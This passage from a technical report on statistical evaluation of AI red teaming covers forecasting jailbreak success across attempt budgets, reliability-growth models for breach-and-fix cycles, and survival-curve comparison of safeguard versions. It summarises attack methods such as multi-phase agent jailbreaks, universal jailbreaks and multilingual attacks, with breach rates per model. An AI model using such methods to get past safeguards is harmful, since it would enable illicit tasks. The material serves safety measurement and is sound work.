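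The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. Since 72% of forecasts were off by a factor of ten at most, an average error of 1.7 means that the rest were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In a narrower comparison, from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

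A smaller experiment came closer to real red teaming. The researchers drew 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's chance of producing that information would exceed 50%.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two attacking models, a cheap one that could write many prompts and an expensive one that wrote better prompts. This identified the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more productive in most cases. When one model was more than 100 times as productive as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

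### How far beyond the data the checks go

| Method | Data used for the forecast | Largest budget checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Hughes and colleagues) | 1,000 attempts per goal | 10,000 attempts for text, 7,200 for images and audio | Average error of 4.6 points |
| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | 100 attempts per goal | 1,000 attempts | Average error of 1.66 points |
| Log-normal spread (Biroli) | 100 variations per goal, with 300 replies to each | 10,000 variations, with one reply to each | Unbreached share off by a factor of about 1.2 |
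| Extreme values (Jones and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 prompts | 90,000 prompts | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |

With 50 attempts per goal instead of 100, SABER's average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points, which supports using the method for forecasts up to 20 times the tested budget. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across up to 500,000 prompts, although they had to reuse prompts to simulate that many. They suggest that their method could extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this. None of the four checks used a frontier model from 2026, and models with stronger safeguards may have more goals near or at zero, where the choice of shape matters most.

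Before trusting a forecast, an evaluator can run a quick check on the system being tested. With 100 attempts per goal, the evaluator can fit the curve to the first ten and see whether it predicts the results of the other 90. Feng and colleagues did something similar with Jailbreak-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini. From ten attempts per goal, SABER predicted an ASR@50 of 93.1%, and the measured rate was 93.3%. A method that fails this check shouldn't be used to forecast 1,000 attempts, although passing it doesn't rule out a ceiling on the success rate at larger budgets.

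### Attackers who change approach

All the forecasts of success over repeated attempts assume that the adversary keeps drawing from the same random process. This assumption is reasonable for a script that varies a request 10,000 times. But a person who has failed 50 times usually tries something else, and the chance of success can then jump to a value that could not have been predicted from the earlier attempts.

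Hughes and colleagues measured how large such a jump can be. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random variations alone took about 6,000 attempts per goal to reach a 74% success rate. Combining them with another known jailbreak reduced this to 274 attempts. A perfect forecast for the random variations alone would have overstated the effort needed by an adversary who thought of the combination by a factor of 22.

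A change of approach can also break the assumption that goals have separate, fixed chances of being breached. Suppose an expert works for 30 hours without a breach and then finds a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most requests in a domain. Within another hour, the expert may breach 150 of 200 goals. A curve fitted to the first 30 hours would have predicted almost no breaches. A fitted curve can also predict too many, because a person who quickly finds the easy breaches may then run out of ideas.

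Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit. It assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, but real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

Testers who forecast from repeated sampling should state which attack strategy the forecast applies to. If they used several strategies, they can fit a separate curve for each and see which have levelled off and which are still rising. None of these curves predicts how long human red teamers will take to find the next strategy that works.

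## Reliability-growth models for repeated testing and fixing

Survival curves, and the forecasts built on them, describe a system that stays the same until its first breach. But a developer who learns of a breach usually fixes it, and the red team then attacks a slightly different system. Over months, this produces a series of breaches, each against a version with more repairs than the last. The developer wants to know whether breaches are becoming rarer and how much effort the next one will take.

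Reliability-growth models describe how a product's failure rate changes as engineers test and repair it. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) lists their three main uses as planning a testing programme, tracking the reliability reached so far and projecting reliability beyond the tests. Using these models for red teaming of language models is a proposal, not an established practice. The closest published applications are to software vulnerabilities and self-driving cars.

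A growth model uses a running total of the team's effort, with each breach recorded at the point where it occurred, whereas a survival analysis uses the time to breach for each attack goal. The growth model counts only the first breach from each flaw (a weakness that many attempts could exploit), because the developer is supposed to remove the flaw before testing continues.

### Two curves for a falling breach rate

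The oldest growth model came from tests of aircraft accessories. In 1964, J. T. Duane divided the total test time by the number of failures so far, and repeated the calculation at each new failure. NIST's *Duane plots* explains that when he plotted these averages against test time on logarithmic scales, the points tended to fall on a straight line. The expected number of failures, or in red teaming breaches, within total effort t is then a power law:

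m(t) = λ × t^β

The parameter λ is the expected number of breaches in the first unit of effort, such as the first hour. The breach rate is constant if the shape parameter β is 1, falls with effort if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. With β at 0.57, doubling the total effort produces about 48% more breaches (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48). The rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβ × t^(β − 1).

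The Crow-AMSAA model gives Duane's empirical line a statistical basis. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains that the model treats failures as random events whose underlying rate follows the power law. The number of breaches in any stretch of effort then has a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, so an evaluator can calculate confidence intervals.

Sources use the letter β for different things. In NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, β is the growth slope, which equals one minus the shape. NIST's rule of thumb puts the growth slope of nearly all industrial improvement programmes between 0.3 (minimally effective) and 0.6 (close to the state of the art). Those programmes dealt with ordinary failures, so the range may not apply to adversaries.

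The Goel-Okumoto model starts from a limited stock of flaws:

m(t) = a × (1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected number of flaws that testers would eventually find, and b is the rate at which they find each remaining flaw. After effort t, a − m(t) flaws are expected to remain, so new breaches occur at the rate b × (a − m(t)). Solving for m(t) with m(0) = 0 gives the formula above. If a is 20 and b is 1% per hour, testers are expected to produce about 0.2 breaches in the first hour and to find half the flaws in about 69 hours.

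The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that every fix works. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) lists a more flexible version, a × (1 − e^(−bt^c)), in which the chance of finding a remaining flaw can rise or fall as testing goes on. Setting c to 1 gives the Goel-Okumoto model.

In the long run, the total number of breaches under Goel-Okumoto approaches the limit *a*, so testers eventually find almost no new ones. Under the power law, the total keeps growing without limit, though possibly very slowly.

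### Five breaches in 400 expert hours

In a hypothetical test, experts spend 400 hours attacking a model and breach its safeguards five times. The developer fixes each flaw as soon as the experts find it.

| Breach | Hour | Hours since the previous breach | Average hours per breach so far | ln(400 / hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 17.5 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 80 | 45 | 26.7 | 1.61 |
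| 4 | 170 | 90 | 42.5 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 330 | 160 | 66 | 0.19 |

The gaps between breaches keep growing, which suggests that the fixes are working. The average over the whole test is 80 hours per breach (400/5), but it mixes the current system with earlier versions.

To estimate the shape, the evaluator uses the logarithms in the last column. Under the power law, each of the five breaches had a probability of (t/400)^β of falling before hour t. It follows that ln(400/hour) has an average of 1/β. The logarithms add up to 8.78, so

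β = 5 / 8.78 = 0.57

The fitted curve passes through five breaches at hour 400, so the current rate is β × 5/400 per hour. The current mean effort between breaches is the inverse, 80/0.57, or about 141 hours. The experts should need about that long per breach if the developer stopped changing the system at hour 400 and they carried on in the same way. The 70 hours after the last breach also count, because the formula uses the time at which the test ended.

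This estimate of the shape tends to be too high with so few breaches. The usual correction replaces 5 with 4 in the numerator, which gives a shape of 0.46 and a current mean effort of 176 hours. NIST's example, which matches the corrected formula, has eight failures in 1,500 hours. The plain average is 188 hours per failure, and the estimate for the end of the test is 333 hours.

Five breaches settle very little, whichever formula the evaluator uses. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* gives limits for the shape based on the chi-square distribution. For five breaches in a test of fixed length, the 95% limits are 3.25 and 20.48, each divided by twice the sum of the logarithms:

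3.25 / 17.56 = 0.18 and 20.48 / 17.56 = 1.17

The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no improvement. If the breach rate had been constant, the breaches would have been at least this concentrated towards the start about 6% of the time. If the estimated shape stayed at 0.57, the team would need at least nine breaches for the upper limit to fall below 1.

The interval for the current mean effort is wider still. Let M be its true value, T the length of the test and S the sum of the logarithms. For a given S, the probability of k breaches is proportional to

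(T × S / M)^k / (k! × (k − 1)!)

The 95% limits on M are about 42 hours, at which five or fewer breaches would have a probability of 2.5%, and 824 hours, at which five or more would. A developer who announced that breaching the system now takes 141 hours instead of 80 would give a false impression of precision.

The choice of model also adds uncertainty. The Goel-Okumoto model, fitted to the same five breaches, gives a = 5.5 and b = 0.6% per hour, which leaves an expected total of about 0.5 undiscovered flaws.

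| | Power law | Goel-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Current mean effort between breaches | 141 hours | 350 hours |
| Expected new breaches in the next 100 hours | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Expected new breaches in the next 1,000 hours | 5.2 | 0.46 |

Both forecasts assume that testing and fixing continue. They differ more than tenfold over the next 1,000 hours, even though the two models fit the data almost equally well. The five breach times are only about 1.15 times as probable under Goel-Okumoto, the better-fitting model, as under the other. Only more testing could show which forecast is closer.

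### Effort instead of time

Reliability engineers usually measure exposure in running time. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argued that this rarely makes sense for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which would reflect money, elapsed time, skill and experience. It would also include work done elsewhere, such as practice on a different system.

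When effort replaces time, the standard definitions still apply, and the survival function becomes what Littlewood and colleagues called the security function. They treated how much effort adversaries will spend in a given year as a separate question. A system's owner needs both the security function and an estimate of that effort to predict the number of breaches, but only the security function describes the system.

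They distinguished between systems that have never been breached, systems repaired after each breach and systems left unrepaired. They matched the repaired systems with the classic growth models. An unrepaired system's flaws stay the same, but its breaches arrive in clusters because one successful attack can open the way to many more with little extra effort.

Littlewood and colleagues were unsure whether the rate of breaches on an unchanged system would be constant. They thought the effects of attackers learning and of attackers trying their best ideas first might roughly cancel out. They also suggested that some systems might never be breached, even with unlimited effort. They called their proposals tentative and suggested experiments with "tame" attackers.

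*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot of this kind at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts attacked a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server. The network was in normal use by other people and configured as the vendor recommended. The researchers planted no vulnerabilities and asked the students to report their actions and reasons. They chose students with similar expertise because they had no good way to convert differences in skill into units of effort.

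In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized from such experiments that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then apply standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. They expected breaches to be likely only in the standard phase. In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), they had attributed breaches in the learning phase mostly to luck.

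During the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one phase of attacks by students on ordinary workstations. Professional attackers might spend much more of their time inventing new methods.

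The phases can also make a growth model misleading. Suppose a team learns for 20 hours without a breach, finds a new flaw every 20 hours for the next 100 hours, and then finds one every 140 hours for the remaining 280. A power law fitted to all 400 hours would typically have a shape parameter of about 0.69, which looks like improvement even if the developer never repaired anything.

### Does vulnerability finding slow as software ages?

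Public records of software vulnerabilities cover far more flaws than any such experiment. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used them to study whether finding and patching security holes makes software noticeably safer. He reported that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods.

Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They identified 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years and searched the code's history to find when each was introduced. Of these, 87 (62%) had been there from the start of the study. At least 61% of the code in the last version was also unchanged since then.

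The researchers focused on those original vulnerabilities so that flaws in newly added code wouldn't hide progress on the old code. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. (These counts sum to one fewer than the total of 87.) The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. Progress was still slow, since it took more than two and a half years for people to report half of the original vulnerabilities found during the study.

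Ozment and Schechter then fitted seven reliability-growth models, and only one was acceptably accurate. In that model, named after the software engineer John Musa, the expected number of vulnerabilities grows with the logarithm of time. The estimated rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, or from about one every 20 days to one every 42.

They also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities. This figure is hard to interpret because the expected number of failures grows without limit in Hong and colleagues' form of the model, so there is no finite total to take a percentage of.

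A later study also found this decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser, including 1,630 vulnerabilities. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

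These counts don't measure how hard people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't include the number of searchers, their skill or the hours they spent. If searchers spent half as much time on the old code in the second half of the study, the effort per discovery rose by only about 4%, and the fall from 58 to 28 is almost no evidence that the code became more secure.

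Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla project, which makes Firefox, the number of people contributing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More vulnerabilities may simply have required more people to fix them, but more people may also have found more vulnerabilities. A red team can avoid this ambiguity by recording the hours it spends testing.

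### Self-driving cars and miles driven

Self-driving cars are the closest case in AI, because companies testing them in California report both failures and exposure. A disengagement occurs when the car's software or the backup driver determines that the driver needs to take over. Hong and colleagues describe Min and colleagues' analysis of disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

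The analysis adjusts for exposure by multiplying a baseline rate, which can change over time, by the distance each car drives:

rate for car i at time t = baseline rate(t) × miles driven by car i at time t

At a baseline of 0.5 disengagements per thousand miles, a car that drives 2,000 miles a month should have about one disengagement a month. If the company doubles its driving, disengagements double but the baseline stays the same. The vulnerability studies lacked the data to adjust counts for the amount of testing in this way. In red teaming, tester hours or attempts could replace miles.

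The baseline rate fell over the two years at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but stayed level at Zoox, at just above 0.5 per thousand miles. Standard growth curves fit Waymo's disengagements reasonably well, although a more flexible curve fit them more closely.

Part of any decline could come from drivers becoming less ready to intervene, much as a red team's results can change when the judge becomes more lenient. A more important difference from red teaming is that road conditions aren't chosen to expose the software's weaknesses. A mile driven this year involves roughly the same kinds of situations as one driven last year, whereas red teamers may spend their next hour on a completely new idea.

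### Objections to growth models under attack

A growth model assumes that inputs keep coming from the same source. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this could ever be quite true of attacks, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones. The five breach times in the hypothetical test could therefore have been the same because the experts were running out of ideas, even if none of the fixes protected against other attacks.

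Littlewood and colleagues also replied, in part, that ordinary users too produce inputs no designer anticipated, and that an unforeseen input looks much the same to the owner whether or not someone intended it. Even so, the estimate of 141 hours applies only to these experts with these methods. A developer can separate the effect of the repairs from the testers' exhaustion by giving the current version to new testers of similar skill who haven't seen the earlier results.

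#### Patches that block one wording

Fixing a breach may not remove the flaw behind it. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse one fictional scenario while a slightly different one still works. Suppose the experts in the invented test try three new wordings after the breach at hour 330, and these work at hours 331, 332 and 333. If the evaluator counts them as separate breaches, the estimated shape rises from 0.57 to 0.86 and the current mean effort falls from 141 hours to 58.

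The evaluator therefore needs a rule for deciding when two breaches come from the same flaw. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as one. That keeps clusters from dominating the results, but in red teaming it could hide a failed patch. Reporting the estimate with and without this grouping would be safer.

Some engineering models allow for incomplete repairs directly. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) describes projection models with a fix-effectiveness factor, which is the share of a flaw's failure rate that a repair removes. Suppose that known flaws cause a breach every 20 hours on average and undiscovered flaws add one every 200 hours. If the repairs remove 80% of the rate from the known flaws, the new rate is

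0.2 × 1/20 + 1/200 = 0.015 per hour

That is one breach every 67 hours, whereas perfect repairs would have left one every 200 hours. The developer can estimate the factor by having testers attack each repaired flaw again with new wordings.

CSIAC's models also cover fixes that developers delay until the end of a test. Modeling delayed fixes may suit AI better than the smooth curves do, because retraining a model takes time and a developer may well release several repairs together. The breach rate should then stay level within each version and drop at the next release.

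#### Fixes that open new holes

A repair can also create a flaw. The Goel-Okumoto model rules this out, because its number of remaining flaws can only fall. The power law allows the failure rate to rise steadily, when the shape parameter is above 1, but not to fall and then jump. Hong and colleagues mention models with bathtub-shaped curves, in which the failure rate falls and later rises.

A better fit wouldn't explain why the rate rose, however. The OpenBSD study offers a more direct approach, finding out when each flaw first appeared. Developers of language models can't look this up in the code, but they can keep the original version of the model and try each new attack on it. If the attack works there too, the flaw was probably present from the start, and if it fails, a later change may have introduced the flaw. Because the model's replies vary at random, each check needs several attempts.

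#### Testers who improve

The amount testers can do in an hour changes as they become more skilled, teams change and AI attackers get upgrades. Suppose the experts in the invented test received a better AI assistant at hour 200 that doubled what they could do in an hour. The last 200 hours were then equivalent to 400 of the original ones, so the test lasted 600 original hours and the last breach came at hour 460. These figures give a shape of 0.48 instead of 0.57 and a current mean effort of about 251 original hours, so the safeguards had improved more than the unadjusted estimate suggested. If the testers had become tired or careless instead, the unadjusted estimate would have exaggerated the improvement.

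This correction requires a way to measure the testers' skill, which is hard to find, as the case of the students at Chalmers shows. Testers could periodically attack an unchanged reference system to see whether they breach it faster, but those who remember its flaws will do so even if their general skill hasn't improved.

How a team divides its hours also matters. In the simplest model, 40 people working 10 hours each are equivalent to four people working 100 hours each. Littlewood and colleagues questioned that assumption. It could fail if the three-phase hypothesis is right, because 40 newcomers might spend most of their 10 hours learning.

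#### A rate that never reaches zero

The usual models for software assume that enough testing and repair will eventually make it almost perfectly reliable. Hong and colleagues point out that this may not hold for AI, which can have errors that no repair removes. They cite a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that combines a falling failure rate with a constant one. If the falling part follows Goel-Okumoto, the expected number of breaches is

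m(t) = a × (1 − e^(−bt)) + c × t

where c is the rate that repairs can't reduce. If c is one breach per 500 hours, no number of repairs will raise the mean effort between breaches above 500 hours. A language model could well have such a minimum rate, because training can make a harmful reply very unlikely without making it impossible.

Estimating c takes a long test, since its effect becomes clear only after most of the fixable flaws are gone. At one breach per 500 hours, a team would need about 2,500 more hours to see five such breaches. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems of modest security, because only those would produce enough breaches to study. Growth models are therefore hardest to test on strong safeguards, where developers most need reliable estimates.

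## Comparing safeguards across versions

A growth model tracks one system through many small repairs. When developers release a whole new version, they want to know how much more effort a breach takes than before. If the red team has a time-to-breach curve for each version, the log-rank test checks whether the curves differ, and the hazard ratio and the restricted mean measure by how much. The results of all three can change with the budget.

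### Two versions whose curves cross

In a hypothetical test, a red team makes up to ten attempts at each of the same 100 goals on an old and a new version. On the old version, it breaches ten more goals with each of the first five attempts and five more with each of the next five. The new version has a filter that blocks 60 goals outright, but other changes have made the remaining 40 easier to breach. The red team breaches 30 of these on the first attempt, seven on the second and three on the third.

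| Share breached after attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| New version | 30% | 37% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The log-rank test compares the breaches on the new version with the number expected if both versions were equally hard to breach. At the second attempt, 90 goals remain on the old version and 70 on the new one, and there are 17 breaches in all. The new version's expected number is 17 × 70/160, or 7.4, and the actual number is 7. The evaluator adds up the actual breaches (O) and the expected breaches (E) over all attempts. The variance of the difference is

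V = sum of d × (n_old × n_new / n²) × (n − d) / (n − 1)

where d is the number of breaches at an attempt and n the number of goals under test. Dividing O − E by √V gives a z-score, and a score beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The hazard ratio is the new version's hazard divided by the old one's. Statisticians usually estimate it with a Cox model, which assumes the ratio is the same at every attempt. A quick approximation from the log-rank sums is e^((O − E)/V).

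The restricted mean is the area under the time-to-breach curve up to a stated budget. If effort is measured in attempts, the evaluator can calculate it by adding up the share of goals breached after each attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, a goal breached on the first attempt contributes 10, one breached on the last contributes 1, and an unbreached goal contributes nothing.

| Budget | O | E | z-score | Hazard ratio | Restricted mean, old | Restricted mean, new |
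|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 37 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 5 attempts | 40 | 42.8 | −0.6 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| 10 attempts | 40 | 57.9 | −3.6 | 0.49 | 4.75 | 3.87 |

The new version is significantly weaker than the old one when adversaries get two attempts per goal, and significantly stronger when they get ten. With five attempts, the log-rank test shows no significant difference. A developer who reported only the hazard ratio of 0.49 would be telling customers that the update halved the risk, even though an adversary with two attempts now breaches nearly twice as many goals. The true ratio is 3 at the first attempt and zero from the fourth on, so 0.49 doesn't describe the ratio at any particular attempt.

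The restricted mean doesn't assume a constant ratio, but it also needs a stated budget. The curves meet at four attempts, but the restricted mean favours the old version for budgets up to seven and the new one from eight, because early breaches keep adding to the area. It is less decisive here than the log-rank test. If results on the two versions are independent, the 95% interval for the difference with a budget of ten attempts runs from 2.1 attempts in the new version's favour to 0.3 in the old one's.

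Some researchers instead report the area under the survival curve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for AI agents over 20 steps, with a claim that ends the episode as the event instead of a breach. The area is then the average number of steps an agent lasts. The equivalent in the invented test is the average number of attempts per goal, which is 6.0 on the old version and 6.5 on the new one.

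### Comparing each goal with itself

Curves that never cross can still produce a misleading hazard ratio if goals differ in difficulty. In the earlier list of 200 goals, half have a 50% chance of a breach per attempt and half have a 1% chance. If a new version halves the chance on every goal, the pooled hazard at the first attempt falls from 25.5% to 12.8%, a ratio of 0.5. At the fifth attempt, the hazard is 4.0% on the old version and 6.5% on the new one, a ratio of 1.6. By then nearly all the easy goals have been breached on the old version, while many remain on the new one, which makes the new version look weaker.

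A Cox model stratified by goal avoids this problem by giving each goal its own baseline:

hazard of goal i at attempt t = baseline of goal i at t × e^(βx)

Here x is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and e^β is the hazard ratio. The baselines can have any shape, so the model compares the two versions only within each goal.

If the red team attacks every goal once on each version, up to the same budget, the calculation is short. Only the goals on which one version falls before the other carry information. The probability that the new version is the one to fall first is HR/(1 + HR), where HR is the hazard ratio, so the estimate is

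HR = goals on which the new version fell first / goals on which the old version fell first

Suppose attackers breach the new version first on 30 of 200 goals and the old version first on 60. The other 110 are ties or goals on which they breach neither version. The hazard ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/30 + 1/60), or 0.22, which gives a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.78.

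Strictly, when effort comes in whole attempts, this estimates a ratio of odds, p/(1 − p), which is close to the ratio of chances when the chances are small. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses a model designed for such data, a logistic regression with one row for each agent at each step:

log(h / (1 − h)) = baseline at step t + βx

An evaluator comparing versions could add a term for each goal, and could let β differ between early and late attempts to check whether one ratio is enough.

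### Stretching the curve instead

Accelerated failure-time models describe a difference between versions as a change in the time scale. If the acceleration factor is 2, every breach takes twice as much effort, so the new version's curve is the old one stretched to twice its width:

S_new(t) = S_old(t/2)

This has an advantage when goals differ in difficulty. Halving a small chance of success roughly doubles the time to breach on each goal, and therefore the width of the pooled curve, whatever the mix of goals. In the list of 200 goals, the red team breaches 50.9% within five attempts on the old version and 49.6% within ten on the new one. A factor of about 2 therefore describes the comparison well, even though the pooled hazard ratio ranged from 0.5 to 1.6.

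When the curves cross, this measure also can't show which version is safer overall. In the invented test, reaching 30% success took three attempts on the old version and one on the new, a factor of one third. Reaching 50% took five attempts on the old version and more than ten on the new, a factor of more than 2.

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested both kinds of model on conversations with nine language models. Each conversation began with a question that the language model answered correctly, followed by up to eight challenges such as "Are you sure?" The event was the first wrong answer, rather than a breach.

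They used Schoenfeld residuals to check the Cox model's assumption that each factor's effect stays constant over time. The effect of an abrupt topic change between two prompts varied over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model). The evidence of variation over the conversation was stronger for the differences between models in their sensitivity to topic changes (p = 0.003). Two versions of a safeguard could easily differ in the same way, with one weaker early in a conversation and the other weaker later.

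Li and colleagues conclude that accelerated failure-time models suit such data better. Their average prediction error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, was about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. But one of the best performers was the Weibull model, which has proportional hazards built in. Its hazard is

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1)

Multiplying the time scale λ by a factor a multiplies the Weibull hazard by a^(−k) at every t, so the ratio between two groups is constant. Dropping the proportional hazards assumption therefore can't explain why the Weibull model did better. The Cox models also used inputs updated at each turn, while the others used summaries of each conversation. Always forecasting 50% would give an error of 0.25, so something else was probably wrong with the Cox forecasts. The residual tests are the more useful part of the study for comparing versions.

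### STING: five models and seven languages

The fullest published use of these methods in red teaming is *Helpful to a Fault*, the study of AI agents and illicit tasks mentioned earlier. In its automated red-teaming system, STING, a strategist model splits a harmful task into phases, and an attacker model pursues them in conversation with the target. Two judge models check for refusals and for completed phases. An attempt counts as a breach only if the target completes every phase.

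The researchers used 176 prompts, made from 44 harmful tasks with four wordings each. STING tried up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first breach. The table shows the results in English. Task completion is a score out of 100 for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

| Target | Task completion, one direct request | Task completion, best of up to ten strategies | Prompts breached within ten strategies |
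|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on a direct request but only the third highest against STING, so the models' ranking depended on the attack and its budget. Some of STING's advantage comes from repetition, because the direct request got only one try.

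The study plots a discovery curve for each model, which is a time-to-breach curve that measures effort in strategies. It summarises each curve by its Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, the same sum of shares as in the invented test. With ten strategies, the measure would be 10 for a model that was always breached by the first strategy and 0 for one that was never breached. The five models were in the same order at every number of strategies, so the restricted mean gave the same ranking as the final success rate. The published confidence bands are probably too narrow because they treat the 176 prompts as independent, although four wordings of one task are likely to succeed or fail together.

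The researchers compared languages by fitting a Cox model stratified by harmful intent, with English as the reference. The table gives 95% intervals for the hazard ratios. A hazard ratio above 1 means that the agent was easier to breach in that language than in English.

| Attack language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
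| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Some of the five lie above 1 and others below, so the study doesn't support the common finding that chatbots are easier to exploit in less widely used languages.

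A hazard ratio can reveal a difference that final breach rates barely show. After ten strategies against Qwen3-Next, STING had breached 80% of prompts in Telugu and 85% in English, but the hazard ratio is well below 1, which suggests that breaches in Telugu took more strategies. The conversations showed the model making mistakes with its tools, so that it did much of the harmful task without achieving the goal. The low ratio therefore doesn't mean the model was more careful in Telugu. A new version of a safeguard could look better for the same reason if the update made the model more prone to such mistakes.

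The researchers also calculated the share of prompts for which STING breached the safeguards in at least one of the seven languages. For GPT-5.1, this share was 77%, compared with 44% in English alone. But an adversary who uses all seven languages gets seven times as many tries, which would probably have raised the rate even if every try had been in English.

### From languages to versions

An evaluator can compare versions with the same model by replacing the language term with a version term. It is just as important to stratify by goal and to try the same strategies in the same order on both versions.

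STING's strategist wrote its plans in English without seeing the target's replies, and the attacker used those plans in every language. Comparisons between versions don't automatically have this independence from the target, because a red team often starts with strategies it worked out against the old version, which the developer has since tried to block.

*Helpful to a Fault* also compared one model with and without added safeguards, which is close to a version comparison. With up to five strategies per prompt, an instruction to refuse harmful plans reduced Qwen3-Next's task completion in English by 38.9%. OpenAI's moderation filter reduced it by 12.5% and Meta's Prompt Guard classifier by 3.8%. These reductions were measured at a single budget, so they don't show whether the instruction prevented breaches or only delayed them.

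*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares survival curves for the base and safety-trained versions of a model that handles images and text, at two model sizes. The researchers counted a failure at the first of ten turns where a safety score fell below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. At both sizes, the safety-trained version had higher survival than the base model on every part of the benchmark, including when the researchers changed the threshold. Because the curves don't cross, the restricted mean would be higher for the trained version at any budget up to ten turns.

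### Keeping the test the same

A comparison between versions should use the same goals, success criterion, budget and judge, and should measure the judge's errors on each version. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the benchmark's previous release. The 2026 report warns against reading this as improved safety, because the two releases tested different systems with different prompts, attacks and evaluators.

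An average over all goals can hide safeguards getting stronger in one domain and weaker in another. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted universal jailbreaks against two versions of xAI's Grok. They defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than 75% of goals in at least one domain. When experts chose the combinations of techniques, they found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. A developer should therefore report a curve for each domain as well as the overall one.

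The number of breaches, more than the number of goals, determines how small a difference a log-rank test can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% level, with equally large groups, the total needed over both versions is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

An evaluator needs about 65 breaches to detect a new version that halves the hazard, and about 630 to detect one that cuts it by a fifth. Tests of strong safeguards may not produce that many, in which case the evaluator can only rule out large differences.

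### What testers learn on the first version

Evaluators should assign human testers to versions at random. If the most experienced testers all attack the new version, it may look weaker than the old one even if it is stronger.

Each tester can also attack both versions, which removes differences in skill from the comparison but adds the effect of practice. Suppose newcomers take 10 hours to breach the old version and 15 to breach the new one, and practice on either version cuts the time on the other by 40%.

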